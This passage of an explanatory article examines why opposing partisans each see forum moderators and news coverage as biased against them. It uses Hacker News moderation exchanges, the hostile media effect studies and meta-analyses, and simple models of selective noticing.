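# Why opposing sides each see moderators, communities and systems as biased against them

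## What does it mean to see a forum or its moderators as biased?

People with strong views on a dispute often believe that whoever presides over it, such as a forum moderator, newspaper or referee, favours the other side. Their opponents often believe the same person or newspaper is biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect and have studied it mainly among news audiences. Forum moderators encounter it constantly because their users can reply to them.

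Around the end of June 2025, a user of Hacker News, a technology discussion site owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked its moderator, who posts as dang, why it was "always the not pro-israel comments that get moderated". Dang replied that this was far from the case. Just afterwards, he answered a second user who had the opposite complaint. He granted that the site had hosted several major threads about Israel and Gaza, but wrote that users had flagged perhaps a hundred times as many submissions on the topic and that the moderators had let those flags stand. He also denied that the discussion was one-sided, and said he was puzzled by a remark about Saturdays, apparently an allusion to observant Jews being offline.

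Both users had written "always". The moderator's explanation is that people notice and remember what they dislike. He may be right, but he is the one accused of bias, so his denial cannot settle whether either user had a point. That depends on exactly what each user claimed.

### Three claims in one complaint

Some people complain that most of the content on a forum opposes their side. In 2020 a user told dang that Hacker News always seemed to have an overwhelming amount of anti-Google material. Taken literally, that complaint describes what other users post and upvote. If most members dislike Google, it is true no matter how fair the moderators are.

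The first complainant in the Israel case made a different claim, that the moderators enforce the rules unequally. To check this, one needs to know which posts were penalized and which equally bad posts were not. Part of the claim is undisputed. When a user called the moderation uneven in November 2025, dang agreed and said the main reason was that the moderators "don't come close to seeing everything". But that kind of unevenness could be chance, as when a rude comment survives because nobody looked at it. It is bias between sides only if it mostly favors one of them.

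An accusation of bias can also be about intent, claiming that the people in charge want their own side to win. In an exchange from about 2018, dang described users who feel certain that the moderators are "secretly biased" against them. The user he was answering had claimed that the moderators were motivated by their agreement with Silicon Valley opinion. Dang replied that the user had invented this and had no way of knowing it.

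People who complain of bias easily infer unequal enforcement from a hostile majority, and intent from unequal enforcement, but either inference can be wrong. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderation in online conflicts, reviews field research in which moderators working with vague policies or under heavy pressure were harsher on people who write bluntly or in the vernacular. The study treats this as a failure of neutrality, but it can hurt a political camp without anyone intending it, since a camp with more blunt writers will lose more posts. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) goes further and argues that moderation aimed only at toxic language, regardless of opinion, can still systematically disadvantage an ideological minority, because removing posts changes what everyone else reads and responds to.

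A moderator can also have strong opinions and still apply the rules evenly. In the November 2025 exchange, dang conceded that he and his colleagues no doubt have biases, which differ from person to person, and said that many of their warnings go to commenters they agree with.

### Perceived bias and measured bias

Perceived bias is a person's belief that a forum, moderator, outlet or system favours one side. Measured bias is a difference in how the sides are treated, found by counting decisions against a stated standard. Either can exist without the other. One example of measured bias comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which commissioned an independent audit after dozens of organisations complained about its moderation of Palestinian content. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the auditors found that Meta had wrongly removed posts in both Arabic and Hebrew, but had moderated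 Arabic posts disproportionately. They reported an adverse impact from Meta's enforcement, which does not settle whether the bias was intentional.

The phrase "against a stated standard" matters because opposite complaints can both be true if they rest on different measures. In an invented forum, side A writes 700 posts in a month and side B writes 300. The moderators remove 105 of A's posts and 30 of B's.

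| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 700 | 300 |
| Share of all posts | 70% | 30% |
| Posts removed | 105 | 30 |
| Removal rate | 15% | 10% |

A member of side B who says "most of what I read here is against us" and a member of side A who says "they remove our posts more often than theirs" are both correct. The first is talking about which side outnumbers the other and the second about which side is penalized more, but each could think the other is lying.

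Suppose instead that both make the same claim, that the moderators remove their own side's posts at the higher rate. Write *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> for the two removal rates. Side A is asserting *r*<sub>A</sub> > *r*<sub>B</sub> and side B is asserting *r*<sub>B</sub> > *r*<sub>A</sub>. At most one of these can hold, and if the rates are equal neither does. Even then the choice of measure leaves room for grievance. Had the moderators removed 70 of A's posts and 30 of B's, both rates would be 10 per cent, yet side A could truthfully report losing more than twice as many posts. (None of these figures shows how many posts on each side actually broke the rules, which is often what the quarrel is about.)

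Complaints from both sides do not show that a moderator is neutral, either. When two people make opposite complaints about the same measure, at least one of them is wrong, but the moderator could still favor either side. In 2020, dang compared an angry user to a sports fan who thinks the referees are against his team, but he conceded that the moderators might still be biased. He wrote that the user just could not conclude this from spot observations.

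Sometimes people object to the standard itself. In December 2023 users flagged an article about Gaza and dang left the flags on. He said that two threads on the subject had just drawn well over a thousand comments each, that the votes looked to him as if someone was promoting the piece, and that an outright advocacy article would lead to a worse discussion. A user called giraffe_lady answered that judging a discussion by how calm it is favours whoever is doing the harm, since it is easier to stay calm while hurting someone than while being hurt. Counting flags could not settle that objection, because it is about what should be counted.

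Many complaints about political stories on Hacker News come from a similar disagreement. In a December 2025 comment, dang wrote that he wants users to flag most such stories off the front page, because otherwise Hacker News would turn into a current-affairs site. The objectors, as he understands them, think upvotes alone should decide the ranking. By that standard the site suppresses politics every day, while by dang's it is doing roughly what it should.

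### How moderation works, and how little of it shows

Moderation here means removing, marking, demoting or penalising posts or users under a forum's rules. Moderators are only some of the people who do it. Y Combinator's *two hn announcements* described the Hacker News approach as a mixture of software, human intervention and as much work as ordinary users will do.

Hacker News initially ranks front-page stories by dividing their points by a power of their age, so new stories with many upvotes rise and old ones sink. According to the site's FAQ, the ranking is also affected by user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weightings for particular accounts or websites, and moderators. Anyone with a little "karma", roughly the upvotes a user has received minus the downvotes, can flag a story. Each flag can push the story down, and dang has explained that enough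 flags cause the software to "kill" it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from everyone except users who have turned on a setting to see dead posts. Other users can vouch for a dead post and bring it back. Moderators can also turn off the flags if they think them unfair.

Moderators also have less visible tools. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, a blog post by DeVault (2017), includes a reply in which the Hacker News moderator described lowering the rank of insubstantial or sensational stories, burying duplicates and killing spam. A story lowered in this way typically stays on the front page, just further down, and a reader sees nothing odd. An outside analysis, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), concluded from several days of rankings that 20 per cent of front-page stories were carrying some kind of penalty. That figure is old, but an onlooker still cannot tell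 from a story's fall what caused it.

The programmer James Fisher's essay about his flat-earther parents sat at the top of Hacker News for about an hour, then dropped to 26th place. In *How Hacker News stays interesting*, Fisher (2019) admits that he first thought it was a conspiracy. He wrote to the moderators and learned that one of them had penalized the post, the overheated-discussion software had then kicked in, and users had flagged it. A moderator had indeed acted against his essay, but the stated aim was to dampen the sort of argument such articles start. Someone who never wrote in would have gone on believing in a conspiracy, whereas Fisher came to think the intervention was a good thing.

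Penalties on accounts are even harder to interpret. In 2023 RjQoLCOSwiIKfpm wrote in *Why are 5 comments/day “posting too fast”, what precisely is “too fast”?* about being locked out after five comments in a day, with only a message to slow down. The delay and the anger it caused made the user wonder whether the moderators had an agenda against the opinions in those comments. The penalty was real and specific to the account. dang replied that the site limits people who post too many low-quality comments too quickly or get into flamewars. He did not say which comments had led to the penalty, and the user pointed out that this left nothing to correct.

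Users may not even know who the moderators are. In April 2025, dang introduced a second public moderator in *Announcing tomhow as a public moderator* and mentioned that tomhow had already been doing the job for years.

The best count of how much moderation users miss comes from Reddit, where volunteers run thousands of communities. In *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) obtained the private moderation logs of 126 of them and sorted 64 kinds of action by how easily an outsider could detect them. In the median community, 43 per cent of human moderators' actions were invisible and only 23 per cent were easy to see. A removed comment leaves the word "[removed]" in its place, but only the banned person can see a ban, and practically nobody can see an approval.

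Approvals matter a good deal for perceived bias because readers can't see them. In these logs, human moderators removed about 2,300 posts and comments a day and approved about 2,200, so nearly half of their keep-or-remove decisions were not publicly visible. A reader can see that an ally's comment was removed, but not that the same moderator approved three reported comments by other allies. The reader also can't tell who removed the comment. It was probably a bot, since bots carried out about three-quarters of the comment removals. These exact shares may not hold for Reddit as a whole, because the sample favors communities willing to share their logs. Of the communities studied, 84 already published their logs, and the other 42 were the ones that agreed out of 400 asked.

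Moderation experts who took part in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reported that companies keep some details of moderation secret because they fear helping "bad actors" game the system. The experts also thought that secrecy reduces trust, and that some users never realise moderation has happened.

It also makes measured bias hard to establish. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* that researchers who want to see moderators' actions on Reddit need separate permission from the moderators of every community they study. On Hacker News, the user who called the moderation uneven complained that the site exposes too little data for anyone to know its biases accurately. The complaint seems fair. In January 2026 dang went through all the accounts that had flagged one contested story and found about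 half a dozen, a small fraction of the total, that seemed to be flagging for purely political reasons. He posted a list of other stories the remaining accounts had flagged, and one user replied, "Ultimately we have to trust you." Only someone with dang's access could have made the check.

### Partisans and motivated reasoning

A partisan here is someone strongly committed to one side of a dispute, political or not. Football supporters are partisans, and so are people who love or hate Google. One Hacker News user told dang that he had once been the biggest zealot on the planet for TypeScript, a programming language, and that criticism of it had annoyed him.

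Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the conclusion the reasoner wants. For example, a user whose comment has disappeared may find "I broke a rule" a less comfortable explanation than "the moderators favour the other side", so they search the first for flaws and accept the second after a glance. The term describes how someone arrived at a belief, not whether the belief is true. A user with no wish to feel persecuted could also wrongly conclude that the moderators are biased, without motivated reasoning, because the few removals they saw were misleading.

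How strongly people feel matters as well as which side they are on. Of two people who favour Israel, or two who favour the Palestinians, one may barely notice a hostile comment while the other thinks about it all evening. A study that recorded only which side they were on would treat them as the same. In early 2026 the moderator, dang, described his impression that the more strongly people feel, the more biased the site looks to them. He has years of complaints to draw on, but they come from people who feel strongly enough to write, and he hears much less from committed users who think the moderation is fair.

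## Do opposing sides really see the same material as biased against each of them?

Complaints to a moderator are poor evidence that opposing sides see the same material as biased against their own side. The people who write to dang are mostly annoyed, they are complaining about different threads, and some of them may be right. Vallone, Ross and Lepper listed similar problems with complaints about the press in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985): the press is sometimes biased, some partisans allege bias only to put pressure on editors, and readers who are content, or who think the coverage favors their side, rarely write in. A better test is to show both sides identical material and ask everyone about it, including the people who would never have complained.

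The three Stanford psychologists reached that design in stages. They began with the 1980 American presidential election, when supporters of both main candidates complained about the press. Soon after the vote, *Time* magazine printed two letters about the same pre-election article on Ronald Reagan. One reader called it a "slick hatchet job", and the other asked why the magazine didn't simply endorse him. Three days before the election, the psychologists had surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone. Of these, 66 per cent said the media had generally been fair and impartial, but 89 per cent of those who saw bias thought it went against their own candidate. Among those who thought the media had a favourite, 83 per cent of Jimmy Carter's supporters said it was Reagan, and 96 per cent of Reagan's supporters said it was Carter.

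The 66 per cent matters as much as the 89 per cent that people tend to quote. Even if everyone in the remaining third saw partiality, only about 30 per cent of the sample thought the media were against their candidate. The survey also did not control what people had read or watched, so a Carter supporter and a Reagan supporter could have seen different coverage and each described it accurately.

After the election, Vallone and colleagues asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate specific newspaper and magazine articles. This time the supporters showed no general tendency to see hostile rather than friendly bias. Few of them felt strongly about either man, and most no longer cared about the campaign. The researchers found the result somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that their questions did not produce the effect automatically. They then looked for an issue that people felt more strongly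 about. Because they chose the issue this way, the experiment that made the effect famous can show that it happens, but not how common it is.

### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, shortly after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. American television networks reported at length on the killings and on Israel's share of the responsibility. Within weeks, Vallone and colleagues showed 144 Stanford students six news segments from a ten-day period, totaling 36 minutes.

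Of these students, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 mixed or neutral. Many came from introductory psychology classes, but the researchers also recruited members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations to get enough partisans. Before seeing any of the tape, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel an average of 22 per cent of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students 57 per cent. Most students watched in groups of six to twelve that generally included both sides.

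Afterwards everyone filled in a questionnaire. These were the average answers to some of the main questions:

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
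| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Both partisan groups gave ratings about two points from the "fair" midpoint, in opposite directions. The pro-Israeli students felt that the programmes blamed Israel where they would have excused another country, and the pro-Arab students felt the reverse. Each side also guessed that the editors personally disagreed with it. Hacker News users similarly infer intent from unequal treatment when they call the moderators secretly biased.

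Vallone and colleagues thought the forecasts about neutral viewers were perhaps their most important result. Each side expected the mixed report to turn neutral viewers against it, although people who believe the facts favour their side might expect an open-minded viewer to come round. Partisans would hardly wish to believe that a report will turn others against them, but saying so is a standard part of complaining about the press, so the answers may contain some rhetoric. Richard Perloff later showed the same footage to students who supported neither side. According to Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, it did not change their attitudes to either Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization.

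The result looks at first like the opposite of the one in *They Saw a Game* (1954), for which the psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed supporters of Dartmouth and Princeton a film of a very rough football match between the two colleges. As Vallone and colleagues describe it, the Princeton fans saw a string of Dartmouth atrocities and occasional Princeton retaliation, while the Dartmouth fans saw brutal Princeton provocations and a few measured responses. Each group saw its own team as in the right, whereas the Stanford students saw their own side portrayed as the villain.

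The football fans were judging the fight itself, while the students were judging someone else's account of one. The two reactions are consistent, since a fan who is sure that Dartmouth started the fight will probably think a report blaming both teams equally is slanted.

### Different programmes, or different ideas of fairness?

Later researchers call that last explanation "different standards". The two sides agree on what a report said but disagree on what a fair report would have said. If a programme put about 40 per cent of the blame on Israel, a viewer who thought the right figure was 22 per cent would find it harsh, and one who thought it was 57 per cent would find it lenient, even if they agreed on everything it said.

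The pro-Israeli students reported more than three unfavourable references to Israel in the programme for each favourable one, while the pro-Arab students reported more favourable references than unfavourable ones. Perhaps, then, both sides applied the same standard of fairness but perceived the programme's content differently.

Vallone and colleagues tested this with an analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for some other difference between them. In simplified form, the model is

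bias rating = *a* + *b* × side + *c* × perceived content + error

Here *c* measures how much the bias rating changes with the viewer's report of the content, and *b* is the gap that remains between a pro-Israeli and a pro-Arab student who gave the same account of the content. If the sides disagreed about fairness only because they perceived different programmes, *b* should be close to zero. But the gap was large enough that chance was a very poor explanation (*F*(1, 92) = 30.89, *p* < .001). The same was true of the separate complaints about double standards, the attention paid to Israel's role, and the strength of the case for each side. The study concluded that the sides perceived the content differently and also judged the same perceived content differently.

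The analysis is evidence that the two sides applied different standards, but it doesn't show how much of their disagreement those standards explain. The students' percentages are a crude record of what they perceived, and any perceptual difference that the percentages missed would be included in *b*. A student might also have decided first that the programme was hostile, then guessed a high number of unfavourable references to match. The researchers didn't count the actual references, so nobody knows which side's figures were more accurate.

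The students also gave their answers after the tape had finished. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, asked 102 people about a single newspaper article on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They reported less bias when they rated particular features with the text in front of them than when they rated the whole article without it. Some of the gap in the Beirut study may therefore come from asking the students for an overall verdict from memory. Vallone and colleagues left open whether partisans forget the friendly parts or remember them and label them as hostile.

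### The well-informed and the neutral

Within each side, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more bias against their side, with correlations of .31 among the pro-Israeli students and .41 among the pro-Arab ones. Vallone and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable viewers can think of more facts and arguments that the programme should have included. That seems plausible to me only up to a point, because the students were assessing their own knowledge.

 

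The researchers also gave a 16-item quiz but put little weight on it because the correct answers were disputed, though its results pointed the same way. Self-rated knowledge correlated strongly with emotional involvement (.74), so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, which was 0.9 points from the pro-Israeli average and 2.9 points from the pro-Arab one. They were closer to the pro-Israeli students on every measure, so perhaps the coverage really was biased against Israel and the pro-Israeli students were roughly right.

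Vallone and colleagues advise against that conclusion. They point out that American opinion had generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. Also, only the less knowledgeable neutrals shared the pro-Israeli view, while the better-informed ones fell about midway between the two sides. These cautions are reasonable, but they do not show that the coverage was balanced. The experiment shows that at least one side was wrong about the direction of the slant, but it does not establish that both were.

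### A strike at a parcel company

Christen and colleagues addressed this problem by creating an article that neutral readers would accept as balanced. It covered the 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS, in which 185,000 members of the Teamsters union walked out over wages, full-time jobs and pensions. The researchers assembled the two-page story from published reports, gave each side about the same space, and put each side's view first equally often. They laid it out as a clipping from the *Los Angeles Times*. In a trial run, students with neutral attitudes saw no bias in it.

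The partisans were 84 UPS managers and 51 Teamsters, all with a direct stake in the strike, who answered by post just after the two sides reached a tentative settlement. On a scale from −5 (biased against) to 5 (biased in favour), the managers rated the article 1.2 for its treatment of the Teamsters and −1.0 for its treatment of UPS. The Teamsters' ratings were nearly the reverse, at −1.1 for their own side and 1.1 for UPS. A comparison group of 54 students who supported neither side gave ratings of 0.4 and −0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The neutral readers were therefore in the middle, unlike those in the Beirut study.

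Students who only sympathised with the Teamsters or UPS did not show the effect. Each group thought the article slightly favoured its own side, although these differences could easily be due to chance. Christen and colleagues infer that belonging to an organisation in the dispute matters more than having an opinion about it. They may be right, but the managers and Teamsters also had jobs and pay at stake, so this study cannot separate the effect of membership from that of self-interest.

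The partisans thought the newspaper was against them, but they did not conclude that the public was too. The Teamsters estimated that 69 per cent of Americans supported the strike, and the managers estimated 51 per cent. A Gallup poll taken shortly before the settlement put support at 55 per cent.

### Absolute and relative effects

In both the Beirut and UPS studies, each side said the material favoured the other. Researchers call this the absolute hostile media effect. In the weaker, relative hostile media effect, the two sides agree on which way the material leans, but each sees it as less favourable to itself than the other side does.

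Suppose higher ratings mean "more favourable to side A", and *m* is the neutral midpoint. *R*<sub>A</sub> is side A's average rating, and *R*<sub>B</sub> is side B's.

- Absolute effect: *R*<sub>A</sub> < *m* < *R*<sub>B</sub>
- Relative effect: *R*<sub>A</sub> < *R*<sub>B</sub>, with both averages on the same side of *m*

The Beirut ratings show an absolute effect, because Israel's supporters gave an average of 2.9 and the Palestinians' supporters 6.7, on opposite sides of the neutral 5. If an openly pro-Israeli article got a 6 from Israel's supporters and an 8 from the Palestinians' supporters, that would be a relative effect. In an absolute effect, at least one side is wrong about the direction of the bias, while in a relative effect both sides can be right about the direction and disagree only about the amount.

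### What the studies show together

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim pooled 34 studies and found an average correlation of .296 between people's side and the bias they perceived (95 per cent confidence interval .223 to .367). In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer criticised their statistical methods and their mixing of different kinds of study. He ran a new analysis under a plan registered in advance. He included only studies in which both sides judged the same specified material and could say which way it leaned, which left 46 comparisons from 23 studies.

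Krismer measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the two sides' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a side. In the UPS study, for example, managers' and Teamsters' average ratings of the article's treatment of the Teamsters differed by 2.3 points, and the spread was about 1.56 points. After a small correction for sample size, *g* was 1.46.

Across all the comparisons, the average *g* was 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Hansen and Kim's correlation converts to about 0.62, so the two analyses agree closely despite sharing only 12 studies. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a *g* of 0.67 means that two randomly chosen opponents would differ in the hostile direction about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Roughly a third of pairs would therefore not fit the pattern.

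Individual comparisons also varied widely around the average, from −0.49, where each side saw the material as friendlier to itself than its opponents did, to 2.24. The Beirut experiment, the best-known demonstration, produced that largest effect. Krismer found that the effect shrank in later publications, but this trend depends heavily on the Beirut study, because the next oldest study in his collection dates from 2001.

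The average may be too high. Krismer's tests found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but he could include only studies that reported enough figures. That excluded the failed pilot studies of 1980, whose only record is a paragraph without numbers, and a 1994 study by Roger Giner-Sorolla and Shelly Chaiken, which Christen and colleagues describe as finding weak and inconsistent effects on the abortion issue.

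Of the two meta-analyses, Hansen and Kim's found larger effects among more involved people, while Krismer's found no significant difference. But Krismer counted participants as highly involved only if a study's researchers had measured their views beforehand and kept just the people at the extremes. That rule put the UPS managers and striking Teamsters in the low-involvement group, so his result is hard to take as evidence against Hansen and Kim's.

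Krismer classed 23 comparisons as absolute and 22 as relative. One showed no difference. A few in each class showed the reverse of the effect, with each side rating the material as more favourable to itself than its opponents did. Without those, 21 comparisons fit the absolute effect and 19 the relative one, so neither is clearly more common. The average effect was larger in the absolute class (0.83 against 0.35), but the difference was not statistically significant. The safest generalisation, which covers both forms, is that each side usually rates the material as less favourable to itself than its opponents do. This was true in 40 of 45 comparisons, although some of the gaps were close to zero. The two averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint only about half the time.

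Those proportions depend partly on what researchers showed people. Balanced articles are most likely to produce the absolute effect, while slanted ones tend to produce the relative effect. Real coverage is seldom perfectly balanced, so the relative effect is probably the more useful guide to disputes outside the laboratory.

### Newer tests, including some that failed

*In the eye of the beholder* (2023) also reports both forms of the effect, in two experiments with photographs of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Supporters of each side thought a balanced series of pictures favoured the other side. When the pictures were clearly slanted, the relative effect appeared instead.

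The evidence from elections is less clear. In the week before the 2016 American election, Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020), in *Is Bad News Biased?*, showed 863 voters a short, neutrally worded report of a state opinion poll. About 54 per cent of Donald Trump's voters and 52 per cent of Hillary Clinton's saw at least some bias against their candidate. Voters saw more bias when the poll showed their candidate behind, so some were apparently blaming the report for the news in it. However, the scale ran only from "not at all biased against" to "very biased against" the voter's own candidate, so nobody could answer that the report was biased in their favour, and any doubts about its fairness had to count as hostile bias.

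Wölfle and Schmuck (2025), in *Hostile Legacy Media, Friendly Social Media?*, surveyed 569 people aged 16 to 25 in Austria in December 2023, during the war in Gaza. Respondents perceived a hostile bias in established news media but a friendly bias in what ordinary users posted on social media. They were describing whatever they had seen, so their feeds may really have differed, but the contrast at least suggests that the source affects how people judge bias. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, ran two experiments with about 800 Americans each and similarly found that partisans saw bias in neutral reports from outlets on the other side of politics. This made little difference to their willingness to share the reports.

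Other recent studies did not find the full pattern. Kaufhold (2024) tested 1,332 people, most of them Democrats or Republicans, with material from the cable channels Fox News and MSNBC. Partisans judged content from the other side to be hostile, but not the outlets themselves. Du, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News*, showed 62 Korean and 62 Chinese students one Korean and one Chinese news clip about the war in Ukraine. Before watching, both groups rated the Korean outlet as more hostile, whereas the full pattern would have each group rate the other country's outlet as more hostile. This study is weak evidence against the effect, though, because the students were rating news organisations rather than the clips, and nationality only roughly indicates which side someone takes in that war.

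Partisans may also disagree about which side misinformation targets. In *The Hostile Misinformation Effect*, van Erkel, Hameleers and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,045 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland during the 2024 European Parliament elections. On average, people believed that misinformation targeted their own party much more than its opponents. The belief was stronger among people who identified strongly with their party, held more extreme views, were more interested in politics or were on the right. Some of them could be right, since some parties are targeted more than others, but supporters of two rival parties cannot both be right.

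### Referees, mediators and opinion surveys

Vallone and colleagues expected the effect to extend well beyond news. They suggested, but did not test, that people would see the same bias in other mediators: sports fans in referees, spouses in marriage counsellors, and unions and employers in government arbitrators. The referee example is close to dang's comparison of an angry user with a fan who blames the referees. The replications listed in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* all concern news coverage. Even its sporting example is about how fans judged a newspaper story about their team.

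Findings about news coverage don't automatically extend to referees, arbitrators or moderators, who do more than describe a dispute. A penalty, a settlement or the removal of a comment takes something away from one side, which could make people more suspicious than a news report would. On the other hand, a referee works from a published rulebook, which gives the two sides at least some shared standard to argue from.

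Opinion surveys provide some direct evidence. Mayer (2019) reports in *Your Survey is Biased* that in every survey he ran on energy and natural resources, a few people on opposite sides complained that the questions were slanted against them. He therefore ended a survey of local officials in Colorado and Utah by asking whether it was biased. Of the 300 who completed it, 4.5 per cent said it definitely was and 31.9 per cent said it probably was.

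Sixty-eight of them explained why. About 17 per cent alleged political bias, with one remarking that "universities are run by leftists", while five people thought the survey favoured fossil fuel interests. These opposing complaints came from a small minority. A much larger group, 40 per cent, objected that the answer options were incomplete or left no room to explain. Republicans were hardly more likely than anyone else to call the survey biased. The written answers suggest this is because many of the people who ticked "biased" were not accusing the survey of taking a side, though complaints from the two sides could also have cancelled out.

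## How can uneven noticing give two sides opposite pictures of one forum?

The students in the Beirut experiment all watched the same 36 minutes of television, but nobody reads a whole forum. In 2020 dang estimated that Hacker News got 10,000 to 20,000 posts a day. Even a devoted user sees a small fraction of those and remembers much less. Two users can form opposite pictures of the site because they remember different posts, even if they would agree about every one of them.

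This is roughly how dang (Daniel Gackle) explains the complaints he receives. He had a step-by-step account by 2020 and was still extending it in 2026.

### The notice-dislike account

Dang's 2020 version was a reply to the user who saw too many anti-Google posts. Hacker News is large and opinions on it vary widely, so every reader comes across plenty of posts they dislike. They remember those posts much more strongly than the others and form their impression of the whole site from them. Dang called this the "notice-dislike bias", for want of a better name, and added that it also affects how people feel about the moderators.

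In his fullest statement, from 2026, dang divides the bias into two parts, frequency and impact. Someone who likes Google is more likely to notice an attack on it than a post praising it, and the attack also makes a stronger impression. According to dang, the two effects together are strong enough that people say "always" and "never" about a site where opinion is divided.

He thinks two or three unpleasant posts may be enough to fix the impression permanently, or even one if it criticises the reader's own work. He tells of some people who were agreeing about how nasty Hacker News was. One of them linked to a vile reply he had received, as proof, but the reply was on Twitter. The man insisted that Hacker News was the same. This one case can't show how common the mistake is.

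If the skew is also greater in users who feel more strongly, as dang believes, that would explain why the angriest users on both sides are the most certain, and why each side finds the other's complaint absurd.

### Putting numbers on it

Dang's account can be expressed as an equation, though he never wrote it as one. The equation is simplest in odds, meaning the number of hostile posts for each friendly one. A forum with equal numbers of each has odds of 1 to 1, and one that is 80 per cent hostile has odds of 4 to 1.

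perceived odds of hostility = true odds × (*n*<sub>h</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>f</sub>) × (*w*<sub>h</sub> ÷ *w*<sub>f</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>h</sub> and *n*<sub>f</sub> are the chances that the reader notices a given hostile or friendly post (dang's "frequency"). The weights *w*<sub>h</sub> and *w*<sub>f</sub> are how much a noticed post of each kind adds to the reader's impression (dang's "impact").

In an invented forum, 500 posts favour side A and 500 favour side B. A supporter of A notices 40 per cent of the hostile posts and 20 per cent of the friendly ones, which is 200 hostile posts and 100 friendly ones. The supporter also gives each hostile post double weight, so the 200 count as 400 and the forum seems 80 per cent hostile to A. To a supporter of B with the same habits, it seems 80 per cent hostile to B.

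Only 20 per cent of the forum could be hostile for this reader to think it balanced. The table shows how the result depends on the combined skew, which is the two ratios multiplied together.

| Combined skew | How hostile an evenly split forum looks | Hostile share that looks balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

Both sides can feel outnumbered even when the forum is not evenly split. Suppose 70 per cent of the posts favour A and everyone has a skew of 4. B's supporters think the forum is about 90 per cent hostile, and A's supporters still think it is about 63 per cent hostile. At that skew, both sides see a hostile majority on any forum less lopsided than 80 to 20.

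These numbers are only illustrations. The account is a moderator's observation supported by analogies with laboratory research, and none of the research described below fits the formula to forum data. Nobody knows whether a typical committed user's skew is 4 or 1.1. At 1.1, an even forum would look only 52 per cent hostile, which would prompt few people to write to a moderator.

The weights also hide a problem that came up in the 2026 exchange. The former TypeScript zealot, johnfn, accepted the point about noticing but told dang that hostility towards people who like AI was different in kind. He said nobody had ever attacked his ability as an engineer for liking TypeScript, whereas critics of AI called the things he built with it embarrassing. Dang replied that more people feel more intensely about AI, and he thought this explained the difference.

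I don't think that fully answers johnfn. A personal attack should weigh more than a polite word of agreement, whichever side the reader is on. The ratio *w*<sub>h</sub> ÷ *w*<sub>f</sub> therefore reflects both how bad the hostile posts are and how much the reader's loyalties exaggerate them, and only the exaggeration is a bias. To separate the two, a researcher would have to ask people with no stake in the dispute to judge the same posts.

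The noticing ratio for moderators' decisions could be very large for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Dang compares the aggrieved user to a driver who gets a speeding ticket and feels that the police always let other drivers get away with speeding. But drivers know about their own tickets and seldom hear about anyone else's. Similarly, users know about posting limits on their own accounts but not on their opponents'. If *n*<sub>f</sub> is close to zero, even a dispassionate reader will see a lopsided sample.

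### Small samples and random runs

An impression based on three posts would be unreliable even if people noticed everything equally. On an evenly split forum, three posts picked at random are all hostile one time in eight and all friendly just as often, so chance alone would leave as many readers feeling favored as feeling persecuted.

Uneven noticing skews those errors in one direction. If the reader is twice as likely to notice a hostile post as a friendly one, two-thirds of the posts they notice will be hostile. The chance that the first three are all hostile rises to 30 per cent, and the chance that they are all friendly falls to 4 per cent.

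People also tend to underestimate how streaky random sequences are and mistake the streaks for a pattern, which psychologists call the clustering illusion. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about where German flying bombs were landing, but a statistical analysis published in 1946 found that the hits closely fitted a random distribution. Dang thinks forum users likewise read meaning into random runs of posts or moderation decisions.

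Runs of hostile posts are common even when a forum is evenly split. In a random sequence of 20 posts from such a forum, there is a 48 per cent chance of at least four hostile posts in a row, and a run of three turns up after 14 posts on average. If three hostile posts in a row permanently convince a reader that the forum is against them, and three friendly ones have no comparable effect, then any regular reader will eventually reach that conclusion. Readers on opposing sides will therefore disagree about which side the forum favours, because different runs in the same posts convinced them.

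Not every run is random, however. In basketball, the "hot hand" is the belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Researchers dismissed it for years as a fallacy, but later analyses found some evidence for a small effect. Forum posts and removals also cluster for ordinary reasons. A moderator who opens a bad thread may remove six comments from it in two minutes. If most of them came from one side, a user who notices has seen a real pattern but could still be wrong about its cause.

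### One front page for everybody

Dang believes this is worse on Hacker News than on other large sites because Hacker News is "non-siloed". Reddit divides its users into communities by subject, and Twitter shows people the accounts they follow. On Hacker News, everyone gets the same front page and meets in the same threads.

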